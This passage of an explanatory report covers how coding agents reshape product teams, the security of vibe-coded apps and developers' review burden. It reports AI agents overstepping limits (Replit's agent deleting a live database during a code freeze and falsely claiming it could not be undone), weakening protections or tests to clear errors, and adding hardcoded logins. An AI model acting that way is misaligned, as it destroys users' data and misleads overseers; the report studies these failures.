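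As the amount of code grew, major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. An internal post in April blamed poorly supervised agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". These reports concern AI agents and the amount of AI-written code, and contain no evidence that product managers or other non-engineers who had started to code caused the problems. The reorganisation can't have caused all of them, because infrastructure teams were already warning about reliability in March, two months before the layoffs.

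### What followed at Meta

The share of Meta employees with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in its half-yearly survey. Anger was greatest in the new Applied AI unit, where Meta had assigned engineers to produce training data for its models. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious". In June, Zuckerberg told staff that some of the changes had probably been mistakes that the company could correct, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (2026). Meta let some engineers return to their former teams, and Zuckerberg said he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year.

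Meta has also started to reverse some of its cuts to management. The May layoffs had fallen disproportionately on people who supervise staff, as distinct from product managers. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, reports that by September Meta was asking some Applied AI employees, including former managers, whether they would like to lead teams. The offer is voluntary and covers one division.

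Meta is still trying new ways of working with AI. In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presented Forum, an app for discussions in Facebook groups, as the product of a whole new way of working among Meta's engineers. One successful app can't show how a typical pod performs, and companies seldom publish accounts of projects that went badly.

Zuckerberg admitted in July that agents hadn't improved as fast as he had expected, but he predicted benefits within three to six months. That period is nearly over. Meta's third-quarter results quote him as "seeing velocity across the board" (Meta, 2026), which is hard to check. An update of Bosworth's comparison would be useful, but The Next Web notes that Meta has stopped publishing it. Models have also improved greatly since the spring, so a plan that failed in May might go better now. Bosworth's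 figures can't show whether it would, because they date from when Meta was using older agents.

### Other ways to regroup a team

LinkedIn's builder role is one way to staff a product team. A company can also keep its existing roles and use fewer people in each. Archibong's first pods did this, since their members were still engineers and designers, though the playbook later proposed replacing both titles. Keeping the roles is easier to reverse and doesn't require a designer to become an engineer, but each role may depend on a single person.

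Some companies go further and give each project one engineer. Orosz mentions a fully remote human-resources software start-up with 70 engineers that does this and says it works well, though that is the start-up's assessment of its own idea. The engineer never has to wait for a colleague's code or argue about its design. But the arrangement works badly for a product that needs several kinds of engineering.

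Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, expects teams to need more product managers for each engineer. In a January 2025 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he compared programming and product management to cars and petrol. When cars get cheaper, people buy more of them and need more petrol. Similarly, if software gets cheaper to write, companies will write more of it and need more people to decide what to write. In a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School that June, Ng said that one of his own teams had proposed two product managers for each engineer, when one for every four to seven engineers was normal. He wasn't sure the proposal was a good idea but saw it as a sign of where things were going.

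The direction of Ng's argument is plausible, but the size of the change is more doubtful. Suppose one product manager keeps six engineers busy. For two product managers to keep only one engineer busy, that engineer must work 12 times as fast as before. If AI also makes product managers twice as fast, engineers must become 24 times as fast. A 36% increase, as in Meta's features, would only move the ratio from six engineers per product manager to about 4.4.

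A team can need more product decisions without needing more product managers. Engineers with good product sense can make some of them, and Ng said in the same talk that such engineers often do better. Agents can also take over part of a product manager's research, as one did at Atlassian.

Meta's and LinkedIn's changes in 2026 don't support a move to two product managers per engineer. Archibong's pods had two or three engineers, a designer and no product manager. LinkedIn's builders do both jobs, so there is no ratio to measure. Meta's results give only a total headcount for all jobs, and its layoffs of managers don't bear on Ng's claim because he was talking about a different kind of manager. Testing his prediction would require following the same companies for several years and recording what work people do, since job titles won't be enough if companies call everyone a builder.

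### The arithmetic of small teams

Small teams spend less time keeping each other informed. In a team of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Frederick Brooks made this formula famous among programmers in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he used it to help explain why adding people to a late project can make it later. A team of 15 has 105 pairs, while a pod of four has six. Not every pair needs to talk, but the number of pairs who could misunderstand each other grows much faster than the number of people.

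People on small teams have more trouble covering for each other. Orosz says a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. With six engineers taking week-long turns, each is on call about nine weeks a year. The table applies both calculations to invented teams that run their own rota.

| Team | People | Pairs | Weeks on call per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: one product manager, one designer, six engineers | 8 | 28 | 9 |
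| Merged role: four builders | 4 | 6 | 13, if all four can do it |
| Same roles, fewer people: one product manager, one designer, two engineers | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| One engineer and a product manager | 2 | 1 | 52 |
| Two product managers and one engineer | 3 | 3 | 52 |

Nobody can be on call all year, so the smallest teams have to share a rota with other teams. The engineer who answers an alarm may then know little about the software that has failed. A team of four builders would handle this better than a pod with two engineers, but only if the two or three builders who used to be designers or product managers can repair a broken system at night.

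Absences follow a similar pattern. Suppose that each person is away for 30 of 250 working days, because of holidays, illness and so on, and that absences fall at random. The chance that at least two people in a pod of four are away on the same day is

1 − 0.88⁴ − 4 × 0.12 × 0.88³ ≈ 0.07

so the pod works at half strength or less on about 18 days a year. A team of 15 would lose more than half its members on about one day in 30 years. Real absences cluster around school holidays and outbreaks of flu, which makes things worse for both, but the pod will still suffer far more.

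Merging roles helps teams cover absences. If a pod's only designer is away 30 days a year, the pod has no designer on those days. If all four members can do passable design work, the pod almost always has someone to do it. This gives companies that want very small teams a good reason to want people who can do several jobs, apart from any reduction in handoffs.

Counting the pairs of colleagues within each team also leaves out the work between teams. A unit of 40 people split into four teams of ten has 180 pairs of colleagues within teams and six pairs of teams. Split into ten pods of four, it has 60 pairs of colleagues within pods and 45 pairs of pods. If coordinating two teams takes as much effort as coordinating two colleagues, the totals are 186 for the large teams and 105 for the pods. If it takes more than about three times that effort, the pods need more coordination overall.

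Pods therefore suit products that divide into parts one pod can usually change without asking another. When many pods change the same code, somebody has to coordinate them, which used to be part of a manager's job. This may be one reason Meta now wants a few managers back, although it hasn't given its reasons.

### Should one person do all three jobs?

People in the builder role divide their time between three crafts, so they may get less practice at each. There is some reason to worry about this, because two designers in Ma and colleagues' experiment finished a data science task without understanding their own work. A pod of builders could similarly release a feature with a serious design or security flaw because nobody in the pod knew enough to look for it.

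LinkedIn's specialised agents partly make up for a builder's lack of expertise. For example, a builder who knows little about security can ask an agent to search a proposal for weaknesses before anyone writes the code. This will probably work better as models improve, but a specialist still has to build each agent, keep it up to date and notice when it misses something. The builder role seems to work best when a company keeps its deep experts and lets many pods share them, which is a less drastic change than the job titles suggest.

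People's jobs also overlap more than their titles do, so companies can choose something between pure specialists and complete generalists. Most designers in the Designer Fund survey were already taking on more product or engineering work. A designer who can correct the spacing on a page without asking an engineer saves time for both, and doesn't need to understand databases to do it. Companies may get most of the benefit of merging roles from small tasks like this, and take on most of the risk when they ask the same designer to run the database.

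A harder problem is how beginners learn. Orosz argues that engineers on larger teams get more feedback from colleagues and have more chances to find a mentor. They also have more slack time to work on new ideas or help others. A beginner in a pod whose members work mostly with AI has few people to learn judgement from, and Orosz doubts that AI's judgement is good enough to replace theirs.

The small size of pods makes this worse. A beginner makes up a quarter of a pod of four, compared with a fifteenth of a team of 15. A pod that has to produce several times as much per person will find it hard to give a quarter of its places to someone who is still learning. Meta's plans also leave little room for beginners. Its planners wanted "talent-dense" teams and, according to TechSpot, meant to spend part of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers.

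LinkedIn has responded by training beginners as builders from the start. Its two-year programme keeps open a way into the profession, and graduates won't have to unlearn the old division of labour. They may be better at judging an agent's work than a product manager who took up coding last year, because they will have studied programming and design with experts. It will take several years to find out whether they also become good enough at any one craft to lead others in it.

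Training beginners costs money before it brings any in, and a beginner who becomes a good builder can leave for a competitor. Each company can save money by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere. If most companies do this, experienced builders will become scarce and expensive, and the savings from smaller teams will shrink. LinkedIn can afford to run a training programme anyway, but a start-up with one engineer on each project has nobody free to teach.

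## What goes wrong when this software reaches real users and data?

The most common serious problem is that strangers can read or change private data. Coding agents have also deleted data that people needed and left keys where anyone could copy them. The builder often sees nothing wrong because the app does what they asked for. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly accessible vibe-coded applications and found at least one exploitable weakness in 182 of them.

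### Why an app can look finished and still be unsafe

Someone who builds software without reading the code tests what appears on the screen. They log in, fill in the form, press the button and see the right result. This shows that the app works for its intended users, but few builders think to check whether it also blocks people who shouldn't have access.

In one app that Deng and colleagues audited, the login page looked up the user's email address but never checked the password. The code contained a comment to add the check later. The builder would have tested the login with their own email address and password and seen it work, but trying a wrong password would have exposed the fault in seconds.

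Exposed secret keys are harder to notice. A key is a kind of password that an app uses to call a paid service, such as a language model. If the agent puts the key in the part of the app that runs in visitors' browsers, anyone can copy it and spend the owner's money. In one project, the agent followed written instructions to protect an OpenAI key by shifting each character one or two places along, but anyone who saw the code could shift them back.

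People may not notice that an app has no backups until they need to restore lost data. Heavy use can also reveal faults that don't appear in testing. An app that fetches every record each time a page opens feels fast with 50 records but may stop working with 500,000. A booking form may work for one tester but sell the same seat twice when two customers submit it at the same time.

### How a database ends up open to everyone

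Many vibe-coded apps keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, explains why a database there can be open to everyone without the builder noticing. Suppose a finance employee builds a form on which customers ask for refunds:

1. The agent creates a table with a row for each request, containing the customer's name, email address, bank account and amount. Supabase automatically gives the table a web address through which programs can read it.
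2. The form runs in the customer's browser and contacts that address directly. It sends a key that identifies the app. Every visitor's browser gets the same key, so the key isn't secret and doesn't show who is asking.
3. The form requests only the rows that belong to the customer who has logged in. The builder logs in, sees a single refund and concludes that refunds are private.
4. A stranger opens the browser's developer tools, which list every request a page makes. They copy this one, delete the part that limits it to one customer, and send it again.
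5. The database returns every customer's bank details. A feature called row-level security could have prevented this by limiting which rows each person can use, but it is off until somebody turns it on.

If the table also accepts changes, the stranger can replace a customer's account number with their own.

The repair can take as few as two database commands, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-48757* shows. One turns on row-level security, and the other creates a rule about who may use the table. The rule has to match each row to its owner, because requiring only a login does little good if anyone can open an account.

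Turning the feature on without adding a rule blocks every request, so the form looks broken. A builder may then ask the agent to get rid of the error, and the agent may do so by writing a rule that lets everyone in. Deng and colleagues attributed 8.4% of the weaknesses they found to this sort of fix, which removes a visible error by weakening a protection. In one app, an agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code.

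A sensible access rule can still expose private data, because row-level security controls access to rows but not columns (Abbi Labs, *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?*, 2026). If an app lets everyone read members' profiles to show their usernames, a visitor can also request the email addresses in the same rows. Private details therefore need a separate table.

### What happened in the best-documented cases

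In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. The database held executives' contact details. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

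The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's guide described how to restore an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit recovered the data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

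Lemkin's job would not usually be described as engineering. A professional engineer would probably have given the agent a copy of the database instead of access to the real one, and would have been more likely to look for a backup before believing the data was gone. But Replit sells its agent to people who don't know to do either, so the larger mistake was letting the agent reach live data at all.

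In a second case, in March 2025, Matt Palmer found that many apps built with Lovable had missing or inadequate row-level rules. Strangers could read personal data and, in some databases, add false records. Palmer's (2025) *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* explains that Lovable's apps run mostly in the browser and rely on outside services to store data, which leaves the builder responsible for security.

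NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, notes that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Many of those customers presumably didn't know the rules existed. Their backgrounds must have varied, but a professional who had worked with Supabase would very likely have checked for this fault. Each affected app needed its own rules to fix the fault.

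Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar fault in 2026. Its founder said AI had written all the code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the production database, as wiwi (2026) reports in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*. The database contained 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. A token works like a password, so a stranger could have taken over any agent's account. Securing the database would not be enough, because a copied token keeps working until somebody cancels it.

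Moltbook isn't clearly a non-engineer's mistake, since a founder who writes no code may still be able to read it. A professional review would probably have caught the open database, but an expert who didn't check the database would have missed the problem too.

Security flaws can let strangers change or delete data as well as steal it. A researcher claimed that an app for setting exams and managing grades, built with Lovable, exposed more than 18,000 users. Strangers could change grades and delete accounts, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*. The app lacked row-level rules and proper permissions for each kind of user. It isn't clear whether the builder had any training, but a professional would probably have tested whether students could do things that only teachers should be able to do.

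Some failures come from the platform itself. According to SQ Magazine, older projects on Lovable remained exposed for weeks after someone reported a flaw in the platform in March 2026. An experienced engineer using Lovable could not have fixed the flaw.

### How common the faults are

Deng and colleagues began with GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept 9,041 in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of the code and changes. Of these, 984 were web applications that people could visit, and they picked 200 at random. AI auditors searched each application in four ways, and another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit the suspected faults. Two of the researchers then had to agree on each fault.

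They confirmed 1,186 weaknesses and rated two thirds of them high or critical. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do things they shouldn't. In 54%, an attacker could use injection, which means entering text that the app runs as a command or as part of a page. About half of the apps had faults in how they identified users.

All 200 apps had public code, so the results may not apply to an operations team's private form. The researchers didn't audit any human-written apps in the same way. The 91% therefore shows that vibe-coded apps are often insecure, but not how much less secure they are than other apps.

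Security companies have checked many more apps from the outside. Ganglani describes a survey by the German company Crissy Field, Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* summarises one by UpGuard, and Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports one by Red Access. Symbiotic Security published its own survey as *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026).

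| Company | What it checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase | About 4,000 exposed sensitive data (roughly one in nine) |
| UpGuard | About 300,000 websites that used Supabase | 16,326 databases had open tables, and 9,104 of these held personal data |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 apps that used Supabase, built with five AI tools | 98% had a flaw, and 16% had a critical one |
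| Red Access | 380,000 public items built with four platforms' tools | About 5,000 contained sensitive company data (1.3%) |

The rates range from about 1% to 98% mainly because the companies counted different things. About half of the flaws behind Symbiotic Security's 98% were low-severity or informational. Its 16% figure is a better guide to serious risk, although the company sells security products and so has an interest in reporting a high number.

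Crissy Field found its projects in a public web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026. Of the projects that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in. Many of these records may have been meant to be public, such as a shop's list of products, so the company used software to pick out sensitive material, such as passport images and private messages. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), examples in the company's report include more than 80,000 forum profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages. Crissy Field left out Lovable's own database service, so the total number of exposed apps is probably higher.

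UpGuard's lower rate doesn't prove that Lovable apps are worse than average. UpGuard checked each database for a table called "users", so it could have missed personal data under other names. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames apps written by coding agents, but UpGuard's sample covered websites that used Supabase, no matter how people had built them.

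Red Access's findings come closest to the situation of product managers and operations staff. It found the apps while looking into employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. Some of the tools made an app public unless the user changed a setting, and Google and other search engines listed many of the apps. An employee could publish an internal tool to the world while thinking they had shared it only with colleagues. The number of apps that exposed sensitive information is uncertain, since TheRouter's *AI-Coded Apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 Expose Corporate Data on Open Web* describes the 5,000 as unprotected apps, only about 40% of which held such information.

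All these surveys measure exposure. They don't show how often anyone copied the data or how much harm it did.

### What newer models and safer platforms have changed

Deng and colleagues also tested whether newer models would repeat old mistakes. They chose 70 of the weaknesses, returned each project to its state before the fault, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups three times on each, making 1,680 runs. The standard set-up used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request like one from a non-expert. Each of the others changed one thing:

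| Change to the standard set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Security guide added for the agent | 11.9% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

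The standard set-up avoided about three quarters of the old faults, but some of that may be luck. In 22% of cases, three identical attempts didn't all give the same result. The original agents might therefore also have avoided some faults on a second try, but the researchers didn't rerun them. They also checked each run only for the old fault, so they may have missed new ones.

The strongest of the three models did no better than the mid-range one. Telling the agent that the code had to be ready for production helped far more, perhaps because the agent then treated security as part of the task. Anyone can add that instruction. Newer models are now available and may need less prompting.

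Detailed technical instructions made apps less secure, apparently because the agent followed them more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A product manager who pastes in a specification they don't understand could get a less secure app than one who describes the feature plainly. This is consistent with the Zurich experiment, where better prompts went with better apps, because the students described what an app should do, not how to build it.

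In about a fifth of the runs where the fault came back, the agent acknowledged the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often leaving a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. Non-engineers could therefore prevent some faults without understanding the code, by reading these warnings and asking for a fix.

Platforms can protect people who don't know what to ask. Since 30 October 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables available to outside requests by default, according to Abbi Labs. The refund table would now stay closed until someone opened it. But existing tables keep their old settings, and an agent could still open a new one without adding a suitable rule.

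*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a Lovable security scan that looks for problems and can repair some automatically. The scan was available by December 2025, but Crissy Field still found thousands of exposed projects in the following months. Some may have been older, and some builders may never have run the scan. A safe default seems more useful than an optional check because it also protects projects whose builders don't know about the danger.

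### How much is the AI's fault, and how much is the lack of an engineer?

AI writes insecure code for professionals too. *Vibe Coding Gets You Halfway* (Trent, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Veracode, models introduced known weaknesses in around 40–45% of tasks, and that the share remains large despite recent improvements. Even with thousands of engineers, Meta had more security incidents as its AI agents produced more code.

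Deng and colleagues traced each weakness to one of eight causes:

| Cause | Share of weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a protection that nobody had asked for | 55.5% |
| It used a design suitable only for a demonstration | 14.7% |
| It added a protection in one place but not in others | 9.3% |
| It fixed an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% |
| It left a security step to the user, who didn't do it | 6.1% |
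| It never finished something marked as temporary | 4.2% |
| It relied on a technical feature that didn't exist or didn't work as assumed | 1.1% |
| The instructions asked for something unsafe | 0.8% |

Only two categories, steps left to users and unsafe instructions, came directly from something the user did or failed to do. Together they made up about 7% of the total. In one such case, the agent exported a database as a backup, and the user published it on GitHub along with the code. The true share of unsafe instructions is probably higher, because the researchers could identify them only when a record remained in the project.

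The agent introduced the other 93%, so an engineer using it would have run into many of the same faults, but would have had a better chance of noticing them before release. The missing password check should have been easy to find because it was noted in a code comment. Other faults were easier to miss, even for a professional. In one app, the agent added a check to new functions but left 11 older ones unprotected, which a reviewer who looked only at the new code could easily have overlooked.

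The lack of an engineer matters most when someone has to question what the agent or platform has done. Better code wouldn't have helped Lemkin, who had a backup but seems to have believed he didn't, or the employees who left apps public because they didn't know about a setting.

Non-engineers can find some of the hidden faults by trying things that should fail, such as entering a wrong password, opening a private page without logging in, or viewing one customer's records from another customer's account. They can also check that a backup works by restoring it to a separate copy. These tests require no knowledge of code, but they would reveal the 11 unprotected functions only if someone tried one of those functions.

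## What work remains for developers?

When product managers and operations staff build software with coding agents, developers still have to make that safe, check the changes they submit, and fix the software when it fails. Developers may write very little code themselves. At one company that researchers followed until April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by the end, and each reviewer had twice as many to review as before. US employers advertised more developer jobs in mid-2026 than in early 2025, though most of the increase was in senior jobs.

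### Preparing a place where others can build

Engineers still have plenty to do when they write no code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building and releasing a product with no handwritten code. A commentary on the project, also titled *Harness Engineering*, puts its size at over a million lines and explains that the ban on typing code forced the team to build the instructions, checks and tools that the agents needed. A team whose product managers use agents needs similar preparation, and probably more, because a product manager is less likely than an engineer to notice when an agent goes wrong.

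Part of the preparation is writing a file of instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read when they start work in a repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history). *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an error that one line in this file would have prevented. A payments service stores all times in UTC, the international standard, but the team recorded this decision in a wiki that the agent never sees. When someone asks the agent to add refunds, it uses the server's local time, as most programs do. The tests pass because the test machines happen to run on UTC, and nobody notices the error until months later, when the accounts don't match.

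Experiments have found little benefit from these files overall. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that they didn't generally help agents complete more tasks, but raised costs by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no clear gain in correctness across 288 runs, because the agents failed for lack of programming skill, not project knowledge. But both experiments judged the code by tests, and the local-time error would pass its tests. Gloaguen also found that agents follow specific instructions well but gain nothing from a general overview of the project. So it makes sense to keep the file short and use it for house rules that an agent couldn't guess.

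Engineers can also build shared components, such as a standard form or date display, for agents to reuse. Built In's *How to Unlock Vibe Coding for Your Designers and Product Managers* (2025) recommends such components for teams that let non-engineers change text, styling and layout. A shared component that checks who has logged in would be especially useful, since agents often leave out protections they weren't asked to include.

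Automated tests run on every pull request and block it if something breaks. Engineers need to write the most important tests themselves, such as one that checks that a refund never exceeds the payment. They also need to stop agents from editing these tests, because an agent could otherwise make a failing test pass by weakening it.

Each agent also needs its own copy of the code, so that two agents don't overwrite each other's files. Programmers use a feature called a working tree for this, and any conflicts show up when someone combines the changes. Díaz and colleagues warn that working trees separate only the code, so the agents may still share a database. Engineers can give each agent a test database of invented customers and a password that works only for that database. With this setup, Replit's agent could not have deleted live data.

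The last part of the preparation is setting up a quick way to undo a release. According to InfoQ (2026), Rootly, which makes software for handling incidents, puts every significant feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without new code. Rootly dropped its rule that pull requests must be small, because it cares more about whether it can reverse a change. It considers 3,000 lines of code behind a flag safer than 200 lines that alter a database irreversibly.

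### A product manager's change, from request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop keep asking when their refunds will arrive, and a product manager wants the order page to show the expected date. If engineers have prepared well, the change might go like this:

1. The product manager writes down what the page should show, why customers need it, and some cases to get right, such as an order with no refund.
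2. The agent starts work in its own copy of the code, with a database of invented orders. The instruction file tells it to use the shop's standard date display.
3. The agent makes the change and runs the page. The product manager tries several orders, finds that one without a refund says "Invalid date", and asks for a fix.
4. The product manager submits a pull request, and the automated tests start. The agent has also edited the code that calculates refunds. That code is in a protected folder, so the payments engineers have to approve the edit. They ask the product manager to remove it, because another part of the program already supplies the date.
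5. An AI reviewer looks for faults, and the agent corrects them. An engineer then reads the change and asks what happens over bank holidays, which the product manager knows from talking to customer support.
6. The engineer approves the change, and it goes live with its switch off. The team turns it on for staff, then for a few customers, then for 10% of them, and finally for everyone.
7. The product manager watches for errors and complaints, and can turn the feature off without an engineer's help.

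Atlassian's designers follow a similar path up to the engineers' review. In Atlassian's published example, a designer fixed the glow around the cursor in one of its apps. The company advises designers to work closely with engineers on anything that alters business logic, shared components or security. Under that advice, a product manager could independently change how the page displays the refund date, but not how the shop calculates it.

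Engineers also spend time helping non-engineers ship code. In the Conffab talk *How Engineers Can Enable Designers To Ship Production Code Safely*, a designer at Relevance AI recommends spending 70% of the effort on planning, 20% on making the change and 10% on working alongside an engineer. The speaker also suggests counting how many rounds of review each change needs, to see whether designers are learning or engineers are rewriting their work.

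### How much extra review there is

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on review. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer, and to do so within a year. They met the target in the tenth month.

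| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Size of the median pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99, while the number with reviewer comments rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers did more careful review in total, but most of the additional pull requests got a quick approval or no human attention.

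This didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less.

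Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

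Newman and colleagues also found that 49% of respondents more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% met them less often. Yet 47% said that missing context in written descriptions was now less common, and only 20% said it was more common. AI probably explains both results, because an agent can write a clear description of a change that its author doesn't understand. Reviewers who used to skim a trusted colleague's work can no longer tell how closely that colleague looked at it. One reviewer said that every change now needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

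Now suppose five non-engineers each submit four changes a week. An engineer spends half an hour reading each one. Half of the changes come back for another 15 minutes, and the engineer has to spend an hour rewriting part of one in ten. These times are assumptions. The weekly total is

20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1) = 14.5 hours

For a team of six engineers, this is about 2.4 hours each a week. If they already spend six to ten hours a week on review, their review time increases by about 24% to 40%.

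A change made by a non-engineer takes an average of 43.5 minutes of engineers' time. If an engineer with an agent could make the same change in 20 minutes and a colleague could check it in ten, the engineers would save time by doing it themselves. A non-engineer's change helps them more when it takes a lot of trial and error, such as adjusting a page until it looks right, because the engineer sees only the final version.

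In manager.dev's *When non-devs open PRs*, an engineering manager describes two product managers at one company who read reviewers' comments and improved until they were producing decent code. But their pull requests still drew many comments, and both concluded that coding wasn't the best use of their time.

### How far AI can replace human reviewers

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 old pull requests from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. The best score five months earlier was 47.7%. A review cost about $3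 and took about ten minutes.

The human reviewers' 50% isn't a fair measure of their skill, because it follows from how the researchers chose the bugs. It does let us estimate what a person adds. Together, the human and AI reviewers would have caught all of the first half and 64.2% of the second:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821

The AI reviewer alone would therefore miss about 28 of every 100 known bugs, and the two together would miss 18. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. People were also better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, while AI was better at finding severe bugs.

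AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code than on public projects. In the public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. Finding the rest required knowledge of other parts of the program or of how it behaves when it runs. AI reviewers also performed poorly on large changes.

Some companies already let AI approve code changes by itself. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that this cut the average time to accept a change at Vercel, a web hosting company, from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel rates any change to 100 or more files as high-risk, and a person must always review changes to protected folders.

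Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone approves about 19% of pull requests at the company, where product managers and designers also submit code. The AI reviewer refuses large changes, so people have to split them up. Intercom says it reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its servers' code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. The difference probably overstates AI's advantage, because people may give agents the easier work, but it's a reasonable sign that AI approval hasn't caused a disaster there.

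AI approval seems best suited to small changes that a team can undo. Langfuse's *Code Review* applies the same principle to the company's engineers, who can merge an easily reversed change (a "two-way door") without review but must send one that is hard to reverse (a "one-way door") to a named reviewer. If half of the 20 weekly changes in the example are harmless edits to text and layout that AI can approve, engineers' review time falls from 14.5 hours a week to 7.25.

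It is less clear that AI review helps with the other half. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up. This may be because people with the most to review are the most likely to use AI. An AI reviewer can check that the refund date matches the request, but people have to decide whether customers should see a date that the bank might miss. Of the developers surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards such questions of intent and design.

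### What an engineer on call does

Review won't catch everything, so somebody has to respond when software fails. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a team of eight engineers who take week-long turns on call. A paging system alerts the engineer on duty, who discusses the problem with colleagues in a chat channel and consults runbooks, written instructions for handling known faults.

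If no runbook fits, the engineer has to investigate. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta do this. The engineers establish which services and regions have the problem and when it began, then list possible causes and look for evidence that would distinguish them. A recent software change is an obvious suspect, but its timing doesn't prove that it caused the problem. If the engineers reverse the change and the problem continues, the change probably wasn't the only cause.

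Suppose the shop's order pages stop loading at 2 a.m., a few hours after the refund date feature went live for everyone. The engineer switches the feature off, the pages recover, and the investigation can wait until morning. A reversible release is so valuable when a product manager wrote the code because nobody needs to understand the code to turn it off.

If the new code has also been overwriting dates in the shop's records, turning it off stops further damage but doesn't repair the records. The engineer can see from the code what it did, but has to find out whether that was intended. An author who understood the change could say in a minute that the overwriting was a mistake. But the product manager knows only what the page should show, and a new session with the agent starts without memory of the old one. The engineer therefore has to work out how other parts of the shop depend on those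 dates before changing them back.

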